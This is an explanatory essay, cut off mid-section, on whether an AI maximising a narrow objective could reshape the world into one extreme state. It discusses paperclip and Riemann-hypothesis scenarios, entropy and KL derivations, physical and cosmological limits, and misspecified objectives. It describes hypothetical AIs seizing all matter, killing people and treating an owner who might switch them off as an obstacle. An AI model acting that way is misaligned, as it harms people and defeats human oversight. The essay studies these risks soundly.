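# Could an AI that maximises a goal drive the world into a single state, and how can objectives be written to prevent it?

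## What is the worry, and where did it come from?

The Riemann hypothesis catastrophe is a thought experiment about artificial intelligence that writers usually credit to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI Laboratory. Someone asks a very capable AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers. The AI calculates that more computing power would improve its chances, so it turns all the matter it can reach into computers. The people who wanted the proof die in the process.

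The story illustrates a general worry in AI safety that an AI maximising a narrow objective might rearrange the world into whatever configuration scores highest, at the cost of everything the objective leaves out. In the story, the AI gives no weight to human lives because whoever set its goal mentioned only the proof. Researchers disagree about how likely this outcome is, and about whether a better-written objective would prevent it.

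### From a theorem to paperclips

It is uncertain whether the scenario came from Minsky. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig report in the 2003 edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* that he once suggested it. But the wiki of the Alignment Forum, a site where researchers discuss AI safety, traces it only "possibly" to him.

Minsky did publish a more general warning, in his epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names* (Minsky, 1984). He expected programmers to stop writing out procedures one day and instead tell large programs what they wanted done. He thought this dangerous because the more freedom a program has over the means, the more ways the result can depart from what the user wanted, and the user may notice too late to turn back. He compared the danger to the stories of Faust, the Sorcerer's Apprentice and "The Monkey's Paw". He also thought people were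 wrong to tell themselves that they know what they want and merely cannot express it, because nobody has pure, unmixed wishes waiting to be put into words.

The idea had already appeared in fiction. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, goes back to Jack Williamson's 1947 novelette *With Folded Hands*. In the story, machines ordered to serve people and guard them from harm end up interfering in every part of human life and lobotomising anyone who resists.

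The Riemann story appears under its current name in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length design for benevolent AI. In it, an AI converts the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, and exterminates humanity along the way. Yudkowsky classed this as a "subgoal stomp", in which a step towards a larger goal defeats that goal. Proving a theorem is normally such a step, because people want a proof for somebody to read and do not want it if getting it kills everyone.

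Yudkowsky saw two ways for this to happen. First, an AI might pursue the proof on behalf of the people who asked for it, but not look far enough ahead to see the harm. He thought this unlikely to end in catastrophe. A crude check on how much matter a plan would affect could prompt the AI to examine the consequences more carefully, and an AI clever enough to rebuild the solar system would notice that doing so kills people. He also expected engineers to see plenty of harmless mistakes of the same type in the laboratory first. Second, designers might make the proof the AI's only ultimate goal, a mistake he attributed to "sheer gibbering stupidity". This would remove what he called the "parent-goal context".

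In 2001, Yudkowsky regarded the catastrophe as an avoidable blunder. His confidence depended on designers being able to give the AI the context along with the task. He wrote that the story shocks people because everyone who hears it already knows the behaviour is unfriendly, and that an AI that fully grasped the knowledge behind that judgement might need no compromises in its design. Later writers challenged this, since an AI could fully understand a value and still not act on it.

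The philosopher Nick Bostrom soon retold the story in a short paragraph of *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002). In his version, an AI turns the solar system into "a giant calculating device" to solve a mathematical problem, killing the person who asked it to solve the problem. He ranked this fourth in a list of ways humanity could end suddenly, ordered roughly by probability, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulated universe.

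A year later, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) replaced the theorem with paperclips. He imagined a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The argument behind this *paperclip maximiser* has three parts. First, intelligence does not fix goals, so a brilliant mind could have a goal that humans find absurd. Second, it would keep that goal, because it judges every option by its current goal, and giving it up would mean fewer paperclips. Third, the first superintelligence might have no rival able to stop it. Bostrom also warned of a less obvious failure, a "false utopia" that people would at first judge desirable but that had irreversibly lost something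 essential to human flourishing.

Who thought of the paperclip example is disputed. Yudkowsky mentioned a mind devoted to making endless paperclips on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists, in March 2003, some months before Bostrom presented his paper at a conference. The two versions involve different mistakes. In Bostrom's, a well-meaning team designs the goal badly. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant something else, according to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this debate took place. In his version, the designers give the AI one goal, but its internal processes settle on another that looks arbitrary to humans. Researchers call Bostrom's kind of error a failure of *outer alignment* and Yudkowsky's a failure of *inner alignment*. A better-written objective is a remedy for the first, but helps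 with the second only if training instils what the designers wrote.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called the wider problem *perverse instantiation*, which happens when an AI satisfies its goal in a way that the person who set the goal never meant. In a closely related problem, edge instantiation, the highest-scoring solution tends to lie at a strange extreme. *Superintelligence 12* (Grace, 2014), a summary of Bostrom's chapter for a reading group, gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make people smile. It might act directly on their facial muscles or brain chemistry and bypass the things that usually make them happy.

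Bostrom put the Riemann and paperclip cases in a related category, *infrastructure profusion*, where an AI redirects most resources into equipment for pursuing its goal. The boundary between the categories is blurred, since nobody who asks for a proof intends to ask for a solar system full of computers either. But the smile AI produces only an imitation of what people wanted, while the Riemann AI may produce a genuine proof and cause a disaster by using so many resources to find it.

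### Three meanings of "a single state"

The phrase "optimising the universe into a single state" can mean different things. Taken literally, it means fixing the exact state of every particle. None of the stories above requires that. The atoms in a paperclip at room temperature are constantly moving, so a planet of paperclips could be in any of a vast number of microscopic states, all with the same number of paperclips.

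On a looser reading, a single state means a world filled with copies of one pattern. The paperclip maximiser would produce such a world, as would the AI that turns all matter into computronium. The LessWrong entry adds a third case from Yudkowsky's later writing, in which an AI treats smiles as a measure of human happiness and increases them by "tiling the galaxy with tiny smiling faces". The atoms in each face could still move, but the variety at the scale where people live, including cities, forests and conversations, would be gone.

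The phrase can also describe a world in which a problem has vanished because nothing is left that could have it. In the same entry's example, an AI with the goal of eliminating cancer could achieve this at once by vaporising all humans. The world afterwards could take an enormous range of forms, since desert, ocean and jungle all contain zero human cancers and so tie for the top score. Only the number of cases would be fixed at a single value. Any objective to minimise the number of instances of a harm can be met this way, because removing the possible victims lowers the count as surely as helping them does.

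Most authors fear that an AI could fill the world with one repeated pattern or empty it. Physics may well make it impossible for a machine to set the state of every particle, but that limit would not prevent either outcome.

### The basic concepts, with eight coins

The example of a robot that can move eight coins on a tray is enough to introduce the terms the rest of the debate relies on.

A *state*, or outcome, is one complete way the world could be, at a chosen level of detail. If the tray is the whole world and only the coins' upper faces matter, then "heads on the first five coins, tails on the last three" is one of 2⁸ = 256 states. If the angle of each coin also matters, there are many more.

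An *objective* is a rule that gives each state a score. Economists call it a utility function, and machine-learning researchers often call it a reward function. Here the objective is the number of heads, so scores run from 0 to 8.

Designers can rarely write down what they want so exactly. Instead, they give an AI, or train it on, a *proxy objective*, which only approximates their wishes. Suppose the robot's score comes from a camera that counts portraits on the tray. In ordinary use the count equals the number of coins showing heads, but it also rises if the robot glues a printed portrait over a tail. Similarly, smiles usually accompany happiness, but a capable enough agent can produce smiles without happiness.

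An agent rarely knows for certain which state a plan will produce, so it compares plans by *expected score*. This is the score of each state multiplied by the probability that the plan leads there, summed over all states:

E[U | plan] = Σ P(s | plan) × U(s)

Here U(s) is the score of state s. Say the robot has three plans. It can shake the tray, which leaves every coin to chance and has an expected score of 4. It can turn the coins with a gripper that gets each one right nine times in ten, for an expected score of 8 × 0.9 = 7.2. Or it can use a press, which sets all eight coins to heads with probability 0.95 and otherwise jams, leaving all eight as tails. The press has an expected score of 8 × 0.95 = 7.6.

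A *maximiser* is an agent that always picks the plan with the highest expected score, so it picks the press. It would do so even if the press led by only one ten-thousandth of a head.

*Entropy* measures, in bits, how spread out a probability distribution over states is:

H(P) = −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s)

One fair coin has two equally likely states and an entropy of 1 bit. Each extra fair coin doubles the number of states and adds 1 bit, so eight fair coins have 256 states and an entropy of 8 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten is easier to predict and has an entropy of about 0.47 bits. When one state is certain, the entropy is zero.

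*KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution P is from another distribution Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(s) log₂ [P(s) / Q(s)]

It is zero when the two are the same. If Q is the result of shaking the tray, the robot's plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Expected score | Entropy of the result | KL divergence from shaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shake the tray | 4.0 | 8.00 bits | 0.00 bits |
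| Clumsy gripper | 7.2 | 3.75 bits | 4.25 bits |
| Heavy press | 7.6 | 0.29 bits | 7.71 bits |

In this example, a higher expected score goes with a narrower spread of results and a greater distance from what chance would have produced. This does not always hold, because a press that reliably set every coin to tails would have zero entropy and a score of zero.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. The divergence of the press from shaking is 7.71 bits, but the divergence of shaking from the press is infinite, because shaking can produce states that the press never produces, such as five heads and three tails.

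### Why neither malice nor misunderstanding is needed

Suppose a vase is beside the tray, where the press will crush it. The objective counts only heads, so the expected scores are still 7.6 for the press and 7.2 for the gripper. The maximiser uses the press and destroys the vase to gain an expected 0.4 heads. It has no goal of breaking vases and is following its instructions correctly.

People often object that a really intelligent machine would know what its designers meant. Bostrom's answer, as Grace summarises it, is that the AI does know, but its goal is to make people smile, and nobody gave it the separate goal of doing what its programmers intended. Similarly, the robot may know exactly how fond its owner is of the vase, but that knowledge affects its choice only where it bears on the number of heads. For instance, if the robot predicts that the owner will switch off the press on seeing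 the vase in danger, the owner becomes an obstacle. So the line in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (2014), a press article on Bostrom's work, that the danger comes from an agent that "lacks common sense" is slightly misleading, because the agent can have all the common sense it needs to predict people and still have no reason to defer to them.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Grace quotes at length, raised a different objection. He argued that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Being smart is different from wanting something, he wrote, and the urge to dominate comes from natural selection acting on certain primates. Pinker is right that intelligence and goals are separate, and Bostrom's paperclip example depends on the same premise. But the paperclip maximiser takes control of matter because matter is useful for making paperclips,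 not because it has an urge to dominate. It would do the same for almost any goal that more resources could advance. Pinker's objection would succeed if he showed that designers will not build AIs that pursue a score without limit, but in the passage Grace quotes he only suggests that AI might develop without such ambitions.

The worry depends on an objective that omits something people care about and an agent able to act on that objective at scale. Bostrom supposed an agent of overwhelming intelligence. The LessWrong entry argues that a machine of roughly human ability might be enough if automated systems already ran most of society, since it might gain control of the rest through some fairly narrow trick.

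## Does pursuing a goal squeeze the world into fewer states, and could it reach just one?

An agent that pursues a goal makes some outcomes much more likely and others much less likely. When the robot with the coin tray switched from shaking to the press, the entropy of the result fell from 8 bits to 0.29 bits. In idealised cases, an agent can narrow the possible outcomes to a single state. This is physically impossible for the world as a whole, but an agent could still bring large amounts of matter under tight control.

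### Counting the outcomes that would have been as good

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed counting in bits how strongly an agent has steered the world. The calculation needs the agent's preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worst to best, and a way to count the possible outcomes. Start from the outcome that came about, count every outcome that ranks at least as high, and compare that number with the total:

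optimisation power = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved)

Suppose the robot's score is the number of heads. Only one of the 256 states has eight heads, so reaching it takes log₂ 256 = 8 bits of optimisation. Nine states have at least seven heads, so reaching seven counts as log₂ (256 ÷ 9) = 4.8 bits. Four heads, the average result of shaking the tray, counts as only 0.65 bits, because 163 states have at least four. Each additional bit halves the share of states that score at least as well as the one reached.

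Yudkowsky took a logarithm because the shares are often extremely small. Someone rearranging the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as one of Shakespeare's.

The answer depends heavily on what counts as the unoptimised case. Nearly every possible arrangement of the Earth's atoms is a diffuse gas, with no people and therefore no cancer. If all arrangements count equally, a random one would almost certainly do as well as the AI that ends cancer by vaporising all humans, so that AI gets close to zero bits. Compared with what would have happened without it, the AI gets a great many bits, because people with cancer would almost certainly have gone on existing. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of proposed measures, makes the choice explicit by including a default distribution, which describes what would happen if the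 agent did nothing or took some standard action.

To measure optimisation, an observer also has to know what the agent wanted. Thirty coin flips that produce a random-looking string would count as 30 bits of optimisation for a mind that wanted exactly that string. Yudkowsky's answer was that an observer should attribute a goal only if doing so shortens the total description of events. If a coin always lands heads, "it always lands heads" describes it completely, and saying that something wants heads adds nothing.

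One reader fairly objected in the comments that the formula ignores effort, such as the number of attempts. An agent that tries a million random plans and keeps the best will typically score about 20 bits, the same as an agent that finds an equally good plan at once. But for the question here, the size of the target matters more than the effort needed to hit it.

### Many starting points and few end points

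Yudkowsky's measure applies to an outcome after the fact. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) looked at the process instead, and defined an *optimising system* as a physical system that tends to move from any of a large set of starting configurations towards a much smaller set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way.

Flint's main example is a sealed chamber containing builders, food, materials and a blueprint. Many arrangements of the timber lead to the same finished house. If someone takes down a wall at night, the builders put it back up the next day. A billiard table with moving balls does not qualify, because a nudge to one ball changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap, which the researcher Daniel Filan had raised as a test case against earlier definitions, does not qualify either. The cap keeps water molecules in the bottle but does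 not bring back one that has escaped, and the set of end points is no smaller than the set of starting points.

Some systems can recover from a wider range of disturbances than others. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom by itself, but a barrier on the slope will stop it. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier. A more capable robot can overcome a wider range of obstacles and still reach the same result. Those obstacles include people who want a different result, so the narrowing to fewer states is more worrying when a capable agent causes it than when a valley does.

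The robot also introduces a new weakness. Flipping one sign in its code may make it work just as hard to keep the ball at the highest point. Flint calls this property *retargetability*. A tree is much less retargetable, because changing the shape of its leaves would mean editing the DNA in all its cells at once.

The target set can be large in Flint's account. A tree grows towards its full size, but its branches can divide in countless ways, and cutting one off changes which full-grown tree results. A person trying to get rich has no fixed end point, since a bank balance can always be higher. Even a program that computes the square root of two, which has a single answer, has many physical end points, because Flint counts every arrangement of the computer's atoms in which the right memory cells hold the right digits. His definition makes narrowing part of optimisation, but it sets no threshold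 for how small the target set must be, so it does not imply that the narrowing ends at one state.

### Why a maximiser goes past its own target distribution

In 2021 the alignment researcher John Wentworth linked pursuing a goal to narrowing the world's states more exactly, by showing that maximising expected utility is mathematically the same as making the world easy to describe in a particular code.

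A code here means a way of labelling states with strings of 0s and 1s. An efficient code gives shorter labels to more common states. The ideal label for a state s with probability P(s) is −log₂ P(s) bits long, so a state with probability 1/2 gets one bit and a state with probability 1/8 gets three.

Suppose there are finitely many states and each has a utility u(s). The derivation begins by turning the utilities into probabilities:

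P(s) = 2^u(s) / Z, where Z = Σ 2^u(s)

Each extra point of utility doubles a state's probability, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives the length of each state's label:

−log₂ P(s) = log₂ Z − u(s)

A state with one more point of utility therefore has a label one bit shorter. Now write Q for the distribution over states that the agent's plan produces, and take the average under Q:

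average label length = log₂ Z − (expected utility under Q)

The agent cannot change log₂ Z, so the plan with the highest expected utility is also the plan with the shortest average label. A standard identity from information theory then splits that length into two parts:

average label length = H(Q) + D(Q‖P)

H(Q) is the entropy of the resulting distribution Q, and D(Q‖P) is its KL divergence from P. A maximiser acts as if it had to make the world both predictable and similar to P, giving a one-bit reduction in entropy the same weight as a one-bit reduction in divergence.

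If four states have utilities 3, 2, 1 and 0, then Z = 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15, and P gives the states probabilities of 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15.

| Result of the plan | Expected utility | Entropy (bits) | KL divergence from P (bits) | Average label length (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four states equally likely | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0.41 | 2.41 |
| The distribution P itself | 2.27 | 1.64 | 0.00 | 1.64 |
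| The best state for certain | 3.00 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

One might expect the agent to stop once the world matches P, where the divergence is zero. But going on to certainty adds 0.91 bits of divergence and removes 1.64 bits of entropy. The net saving of 0.73 bits equals the gain in expected utility, from 2.27 to 3. So the maximiser goes past P to a single state. (It would stop at P if its designers also rewarded it for entropy, which is one way of weakening an optimiser.)

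Calling P the agent's target is therefore a little misleading. P also depends on the scale of the utilities, which does not affect what a maximiser does. Doubling all four utilities changes none of its choices but raises the best state's share of P from 53% to 75%, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 99.9%.

The result holds for any utility function over a finite set of states, whether the function counts paperclips or flourishing lives, so it cannot be used to distinguish dangerous goals from good ones. It shows only that an agent with complete control and a unique best state will bring about that state with certainty.

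### When the best plan leaves many states open

Several of those conditions usually fail. The best state may not be unique. If the second state in the example also had a utility of 3, the average label would be 1.25 bits for either top state with certainty or for a fair coin toss between them. The maximiser would have no reason to prefer certainty to the toss, which leaves one bit of entropy. In the cancer example, a huge number of states tie for best.

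There may also be no best state. If utility is the number of paperclips and that number has no upper limit, then for any state there is a better one with more paperclips, so the agent has no final state to reach. The sum Z is then infinite and P does not exist, though we can still compare two states by the difference in length, in bits, between their labels.

Control is often imperfect as well. If the robot aims for the best of the four states but misses one time in ten, landing on any of the others with equal probability, its expected utility is 2.8 and 0.63 bits of entropy remain that it can't remove. A maximiser lowers entropy only as a by-product of getting more utility, so it may even choose the less predictable of two plans. Offered a certain utility of 1 or an even chance of 3 and 0, it takes the gamble, because the expected utility is 1.5.

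Most objectives also specify only some features of the world. Suppose the robot's goal is to have exactly four heads on the tray. Seventy of the 256 patterns satisfy it, so a perfect maximiser could still leave up to 6.1 of the original 8 bits of entropy. With a paperclip maximiser, atoms can likewise move in many ways without changing the number of paperclips. The agent has no reason to fix details the objective leaves out unless doing so helps it reach the goal, but the objective doesn't protect those details either, as the vase beside the tray showed.

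An objective can also score a whole history instead of a final state. If the robot gets a point each time the tray shows a pattern for the first time, its best plan is to show all 256 patterns, which it can do by turning over one coin at a time. An observer who knew the plan could predict every move, but the tray would keep changing until it had shown every pattern. Wentworth's result still applies if each complete history counts as one "state", but then the agent settles on a single history, in which the world may change constantly.

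Even if a maximiser settles on one exact state, that state need not be uniform. Entropy measures uncertainty about which state will occur, not variety within a state. If the robot is sure to produce heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, heads, heads, tails, the entropy is zero, exactly as it is for eight heads. A single state of the world, specified down to the last atom, could contain forests, libraries and billions of people living very different lives. Showing that a maximiser would fill the world with copies of one thing therefore requires a further argument about which states score highest.

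### Order in one place, disorder in another

The derivation set no limit on how far an agent could lower the entropy, but physics does. The most basic limit comes from the way closed systems evolve. A closed system exchanges nothing with its surroundings, and its exact laws of motion never turn two different states into the same one. A thousand possible starting states therefore lead to a thousand possible final states. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd (2000) describe this as the fine-grained entropy, which takes every detail into account, staying constant.

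The press can turn all 256 patterns of coins into eight heads without breaking this rule, because the tray is not a closed system. The coins end up looking the same in every case, so the differences between the starting patterns must survive elsewhere, in the exact motion of molecules in the air and the table. Someone who could track every particle could in principle work out how the coins had started.

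If the universe is closed, an AI inside it cannot literally drive the whole world from many possible initial states into a single final state, because nothing outside the universe could absorb the differences between them. The AI could be certain of the final state of everything only if the initial state had been certain too.

Because the total entropy is constant, an agent whose objective covered every detail of the universe could reduce only the KL divergence. If the four states in the earlier example were the entire universe and were equally likely, its laws could shuffle them but not merge them. Whatever the agent did, the distribution would stay uniform and expected utility would stay at 1.5.

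Agents can optimise in practice because they do not care about everything. Yudkowsky described optimisation as moving entropy out of the variables an agent cares about and into variables it does not. In his example, a switch decides whether the world survives, and someone forces it to the safe setting without knowing its current position. This must put one bit of entropy somewhere else, perhaps in a photon of waste heat that flies off into space and that nobody cares about.

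The second law of thermodynamics concerns coarser descriptions, such as temperature and density, that ignore the exact motion of particles. The entropy of a closed system described this way tends to rise. Builders in a sealed chamber will finish the house, but once the power runs out, everything in the chamber will slowly decay into a uniform mixture of gases. The universe is also heading towards a thin, even spread of matter and energy.

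In everyday terms, this is the closest thing in physics to a single state, since every region would look the same. But as Flint points out, nearly all possible configurations of the universe look like this, so moving towards them hardly narrows the range of possible states.

### The price of erasing a bit

The physicist Rolf Landauer put a minimum price on moving entropy out of a memory. Erasing one random bit means resetting it to 0 whatever it held before, and this releases heat into the surroundings of at least

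k_B × T × ln 2

where T is the temperature in kelvin and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K, about room temperature, it comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, tested Landauer's bound with a single microscopic particle in a trap with two wells, which served as the 0 and 1 of a one-bit memory. They measured the heat released when they erased the bit. As they erased it more slowly, the average heat fell towards the bound and levelled off there.

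The principle still has critics. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review, includes the objection that a logically irreversible operation could in principle be thermodynamically reversible. Even if erasure need not increase total entropy, the erased bit's entropy must still go somewhere, so an agent that tidies one region has to move the disorder elsewhere.

The energy needed to erase information is too small to stop a powerful agent. The Sun's total output, 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, would be enough to erase about 10⁴⁷ bits every second at room temperature. The energy needed per bit is also proportional to temperature, so it will fall as the universe cools. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) describes a strategy of waiting more than a trillion years, until the background temperature has fallen from 2.7 K to about 10⁻³⁰ K, before starting to compute. Ord treats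 the gain in computation as an upper bound, since hardware may never work at such temperatures, and notes that other physicists have questioned the strategy.

Energy is not the main obstacle to putting a small object into one exact state either. Based on the standard figure for iron, a one-gram paperclip at room temperature has about 5 × 10²² bits of entropy. Moving all that entropy into surroundings at 300 K would release at least 150 joules of heat, enough to warm a teaspoon of water by 7°C.

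The harder limit is the third law of thermodynamics. *Quantum Thermodynamics* (2024), a set of lecture notes, gives the modern form, which says that nobody can cool a system all the way to its lowest-energy state, or put it into any perfectly definite quantum state, without unlimited time, energy or complexity in the controls. *Landauer vs. Nernst* (2021) shows a trade-off between these resources. Perfect cooling is possible with finite energy in a finite time, but only with a machine whose energy levels are so numerous and finely spaced that they approach a continuum. An agent could therefore get extremely close to one exact state but never reach it. This would hardly matter for a paperclip maximiser, because warm and cold paperclips count equally towards its goal.

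### What a controller has to know

Control needs information as well as energy. Suppose a coin lies under a cup, equally likely to be heads or tails, and the robot can turn the coin over or leave it alone. If the robot does not look, neither action makes the coin any more predictable. If it looks first, it gains one bit of information and can make sure the coin shows heads, which removes one bit of entropy.

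Touchette and Lloyd proved a general version of this, in which the entropy that a controller can remove from a system satisfies

ΔH(with observation) ≤ ΔH(without observation) + I

Here I is the *mutual information*, the number of bits the controller has learned about the system. Each bit it learns lets it remove at most one more bit of entropy than it could without observing the system.

Blind control can still remove a lot of entropy. The press removes 7.7 bits from the tray without looking at any coin, because it can push the entropy into its surroundings. Touchette and Lloyd also showed that the entropy of the controller and the environment must rise by at least as much as a blind controller removes. Looking first does not avoid this increase, because the robot that checks under the cup now has a random bit in its memory. The physicist Charles Bennett argued in 1982 that a machine can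 in principle gather and store information without dissipating energy, but that clearing its memory for reuse must release at least the heat required by Landauer's principle.

A controller may need a constant supply of information to hold a system in place. In a chaotic system, small differences grow quickly, and if they double at every step, uncertainty about the system's position grows by one bit per step. If every action the controller can take has this effect, the controller has to learn at least one bit per step to stop the system from drifting.

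An agent that creates order in one region must therefore create disorder elsewhere, and often has to keep doing so to maintain that order. It could still cover a planet with paperclips. The planet can radiate its waste heat into space, as the Earth already does, and the agent can keep the paperclips in order for as long as it has a source of power and somewhere colder to send the heat.

### How much matter could it reach?

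Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out what it would take to send self-copying machines to other galaxies. They wanted to know why humanity sees no sign of aliens, but their calculation also gives an idea of how far an expanding AI could spread. They assumed that technology can eventually do anything that happens in nature, and that machines can take over any task people can perform.

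The plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. These power the mining of material for more solar collectors, which power more mining. If each batch takes five years to process and put into orbit, growth is roughly exponential and the mining uses up the planet in 31 years. The collectors form a swarm around the Sun, with enough power to launch probes at every galaxy they could reach. Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator and a rocket to slow it down on arrival.

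| Launch speed | Type of braking rocket | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Nuclear fission | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% of light speed | Nuclear fusion | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% of light speed | Matter–antimatter | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours |

Nobody can build such replicators today, and the time needed depends heavily on their weight. With a 500-tonne replicator, which Armstrong and Sandberg take as a cautious upper limit, the fusion plan would need 11,400 years of the swarm's output instead of six hours. That is still short compared with the journey, which takes millions of years even to nearby galaxies. Energy is therefore unlikely to confine an advanced agent to one solar system, though the calculation doesn't address how likely anyone is to build such an agent.

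Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, light that leaves the Earth today will never reach galaxies that are now more than about 16.5 billion light years away, and no technology could overcome this limit. Ord calls the region inside it the *affectable universe*. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the currently observable universe, and loses about three a year. Ord's total is higher than Armstrong and Sandberg's partly because light travels faster than any probe, and partly because Ord uses a higher estimate of galaxy density. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph, are already beyond the limit.

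These figures hold only if dark energy, the unexplained cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density. If the acceleration faded away, an agent could in principle reach any number of galaxies.

Coordination breaks down well before the outer limit. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculated how much of an expanding civilisation could ever send a message home. Light leaving now can cover a total of about 16.6 billion light years, measured on a grid that expands with the universe, and a colony has to fit both the outward journey and the signal back into that budget. If ships travel at a fraction v of the speed of light, a colony at distance R can report back only if

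R/v + R ≤ 16.6 billion light years

The ships can eventually reach a distance of v × 16.6 billion light years. The ratio of the two regions' volumes gives the share of the final civilisation that can signal home, which is 1/(1 + v)³. This share is one half at 26% of light speed, 30% at 50% of light speed, and about one eighth close to light speed.

Even the regions that can communicate will eventually lose contact. Ord estimates that in about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have cut off our Local Group of 55 galaxies from all others. No agent could keep checking and correcting one exact arrangement of matter across the whole affectable universe, and copies of an agent that had lost contact with each other might gradually develop different goals.

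How much this would hold an agent back depends on its objective. If the objective concerns only the agent's home planet, distant galaxies are useful for the energy and computing power they can send back, and Olson points out that colonies unable to signal home are worth nothing to the agent. If the objective is to make paperclips anywhere, the agent has no reason to stop where signals can no longer reach home, because a factory beyond that horizon can still make them.

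## Why would the world a maximiser chooses look so extreme?

For most objectives that anyone knows how to write down, the highest-scoring state of the world would probably be extreme, though in principle it could be ordinary. Part of the reason is mathematical and concerns where the maximum of a function tends to lie. The other part is that an agent can reach almost any goal more fully if it controls more of the world.

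### The best solution is rarely a typical one

The galaxy of tiny smiling faces began as a reply to the researcher Bill Hibbard, who had suggested using pictures of smiling humans to teach AIs the goal of making people smile. Yudkowsky's *Edge instantiation* explains why the faces would be so small. If the AI has a mass M of matter and each face has mass m, it can make M ÷ m faces, so its score rises as the faces shrink. It scores highest by making the smallest objects that still count as smiling faces, which look nothing like the pictures Hibbard had in mind.

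A maximiser reliably chooses an extreme case, the smallest face that still counts as a smile, because smaller faces mean more faces. Ambiguity alone would not lead to this result, since an AI that picked at random from everything that counts as a smile might pick something odd or something ordinary.

When designers forbid one extreme outcome, they usually get another. Suppose an AI must fill a cauldron, and its score rises with the amount of water. It floods the building. The designers then forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, so it builds a small machine that builds more machines, and these flood the building instead. Even if the goal has an end point, such as four buckets of water, the AI can keep raising its probability of success.

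Tests on a weak system may not reveal the problem. An AI that maximises smiles but has few options might only be able to make people smile by making them happy. It would appear to work as intended until it could make molecular smiley faces.

Edge instantiation is a hypothesis about the objectives people are likely to write, and nobody has proved it for objectives in general. An extreme world could also be good. If human values were simple enough to write down in full, the world that scored highest on them would be the best possible one, however strange it looked. The argument that a maximiser would choose a bad world therefore assumes that human values are complicated, and that an AI will not adopt the unstated ones merely because it is intelligent.

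### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, wrote that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system can affect, the system will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result terrible. In Yudkowsky's illustration, an AI that maximises human safety drives human freedom to zero.

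The word "often" matters because an agent has a reason to change an omitted variable mainly when that variable competes with its score for something scarce.

Suppose a town divides nine units of land among farms, housing and parks. Each use is worth the square root of the units it receives, so the first unit brings more benefit than the ninth. An even split is worth 3 × √3 ≈ 5.20, the highest possible total. Now suppose a planner writes an objective that omits parks. A maximiser gives parks no land, because land raises its score only when used for farms or housing. Those two get 4.5 units each, and the true value falls to 2 × √4.5 ≈ 4.24. If the objective counts only farms, the maximiser gives them all nine units, and the true value falls to √9 = 3.

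The table shows what happens as the maximiser whose goal leaves out parks takes land from them one unit at a time and shares it between the other two uses.

| Units left for parks | Score on the flawed objective | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| 2 | 3.74 | 5.16 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

The score climbs steadily, but the true value hardly changes at first, so someone who inspected the town after one step would find little wrong with it. Losing the first unit of parkland lowers the true value by 0.04, while losing the last unit lowers it by 0.76.

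Optimising a flawed objective can help for a while. If the town starts with seven units of parks and one each of farms and housing, the true value is 4.65. Moving land out of parks raises this to 5.20 at the even split, but further optimisation lowers it to 4.24, below its starting value.

The loss depends on diminishing returns. If each use were worth the number of units it received, every split would have a total value of nine, and leaving out parks would lose no value.

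### When an omission is certain to do harm

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this result. Its model describes the world by L attributes, and a human prefers more of each. A state s is physically possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C rises with every attribute, so all the attributes draw on the same limited capacity. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. The human gives a robot an objective that rises with J of the attributes (J < L) and ignores the rest. The robot then changes the world gradually until its score is as high as possible.

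If the world settles into a final state, every attribute the objective ignores is at its lowest possible value. If one of them were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the capacity this frees to raise an attribute that counts towards its score. The score would go up, so the state could not have been final.

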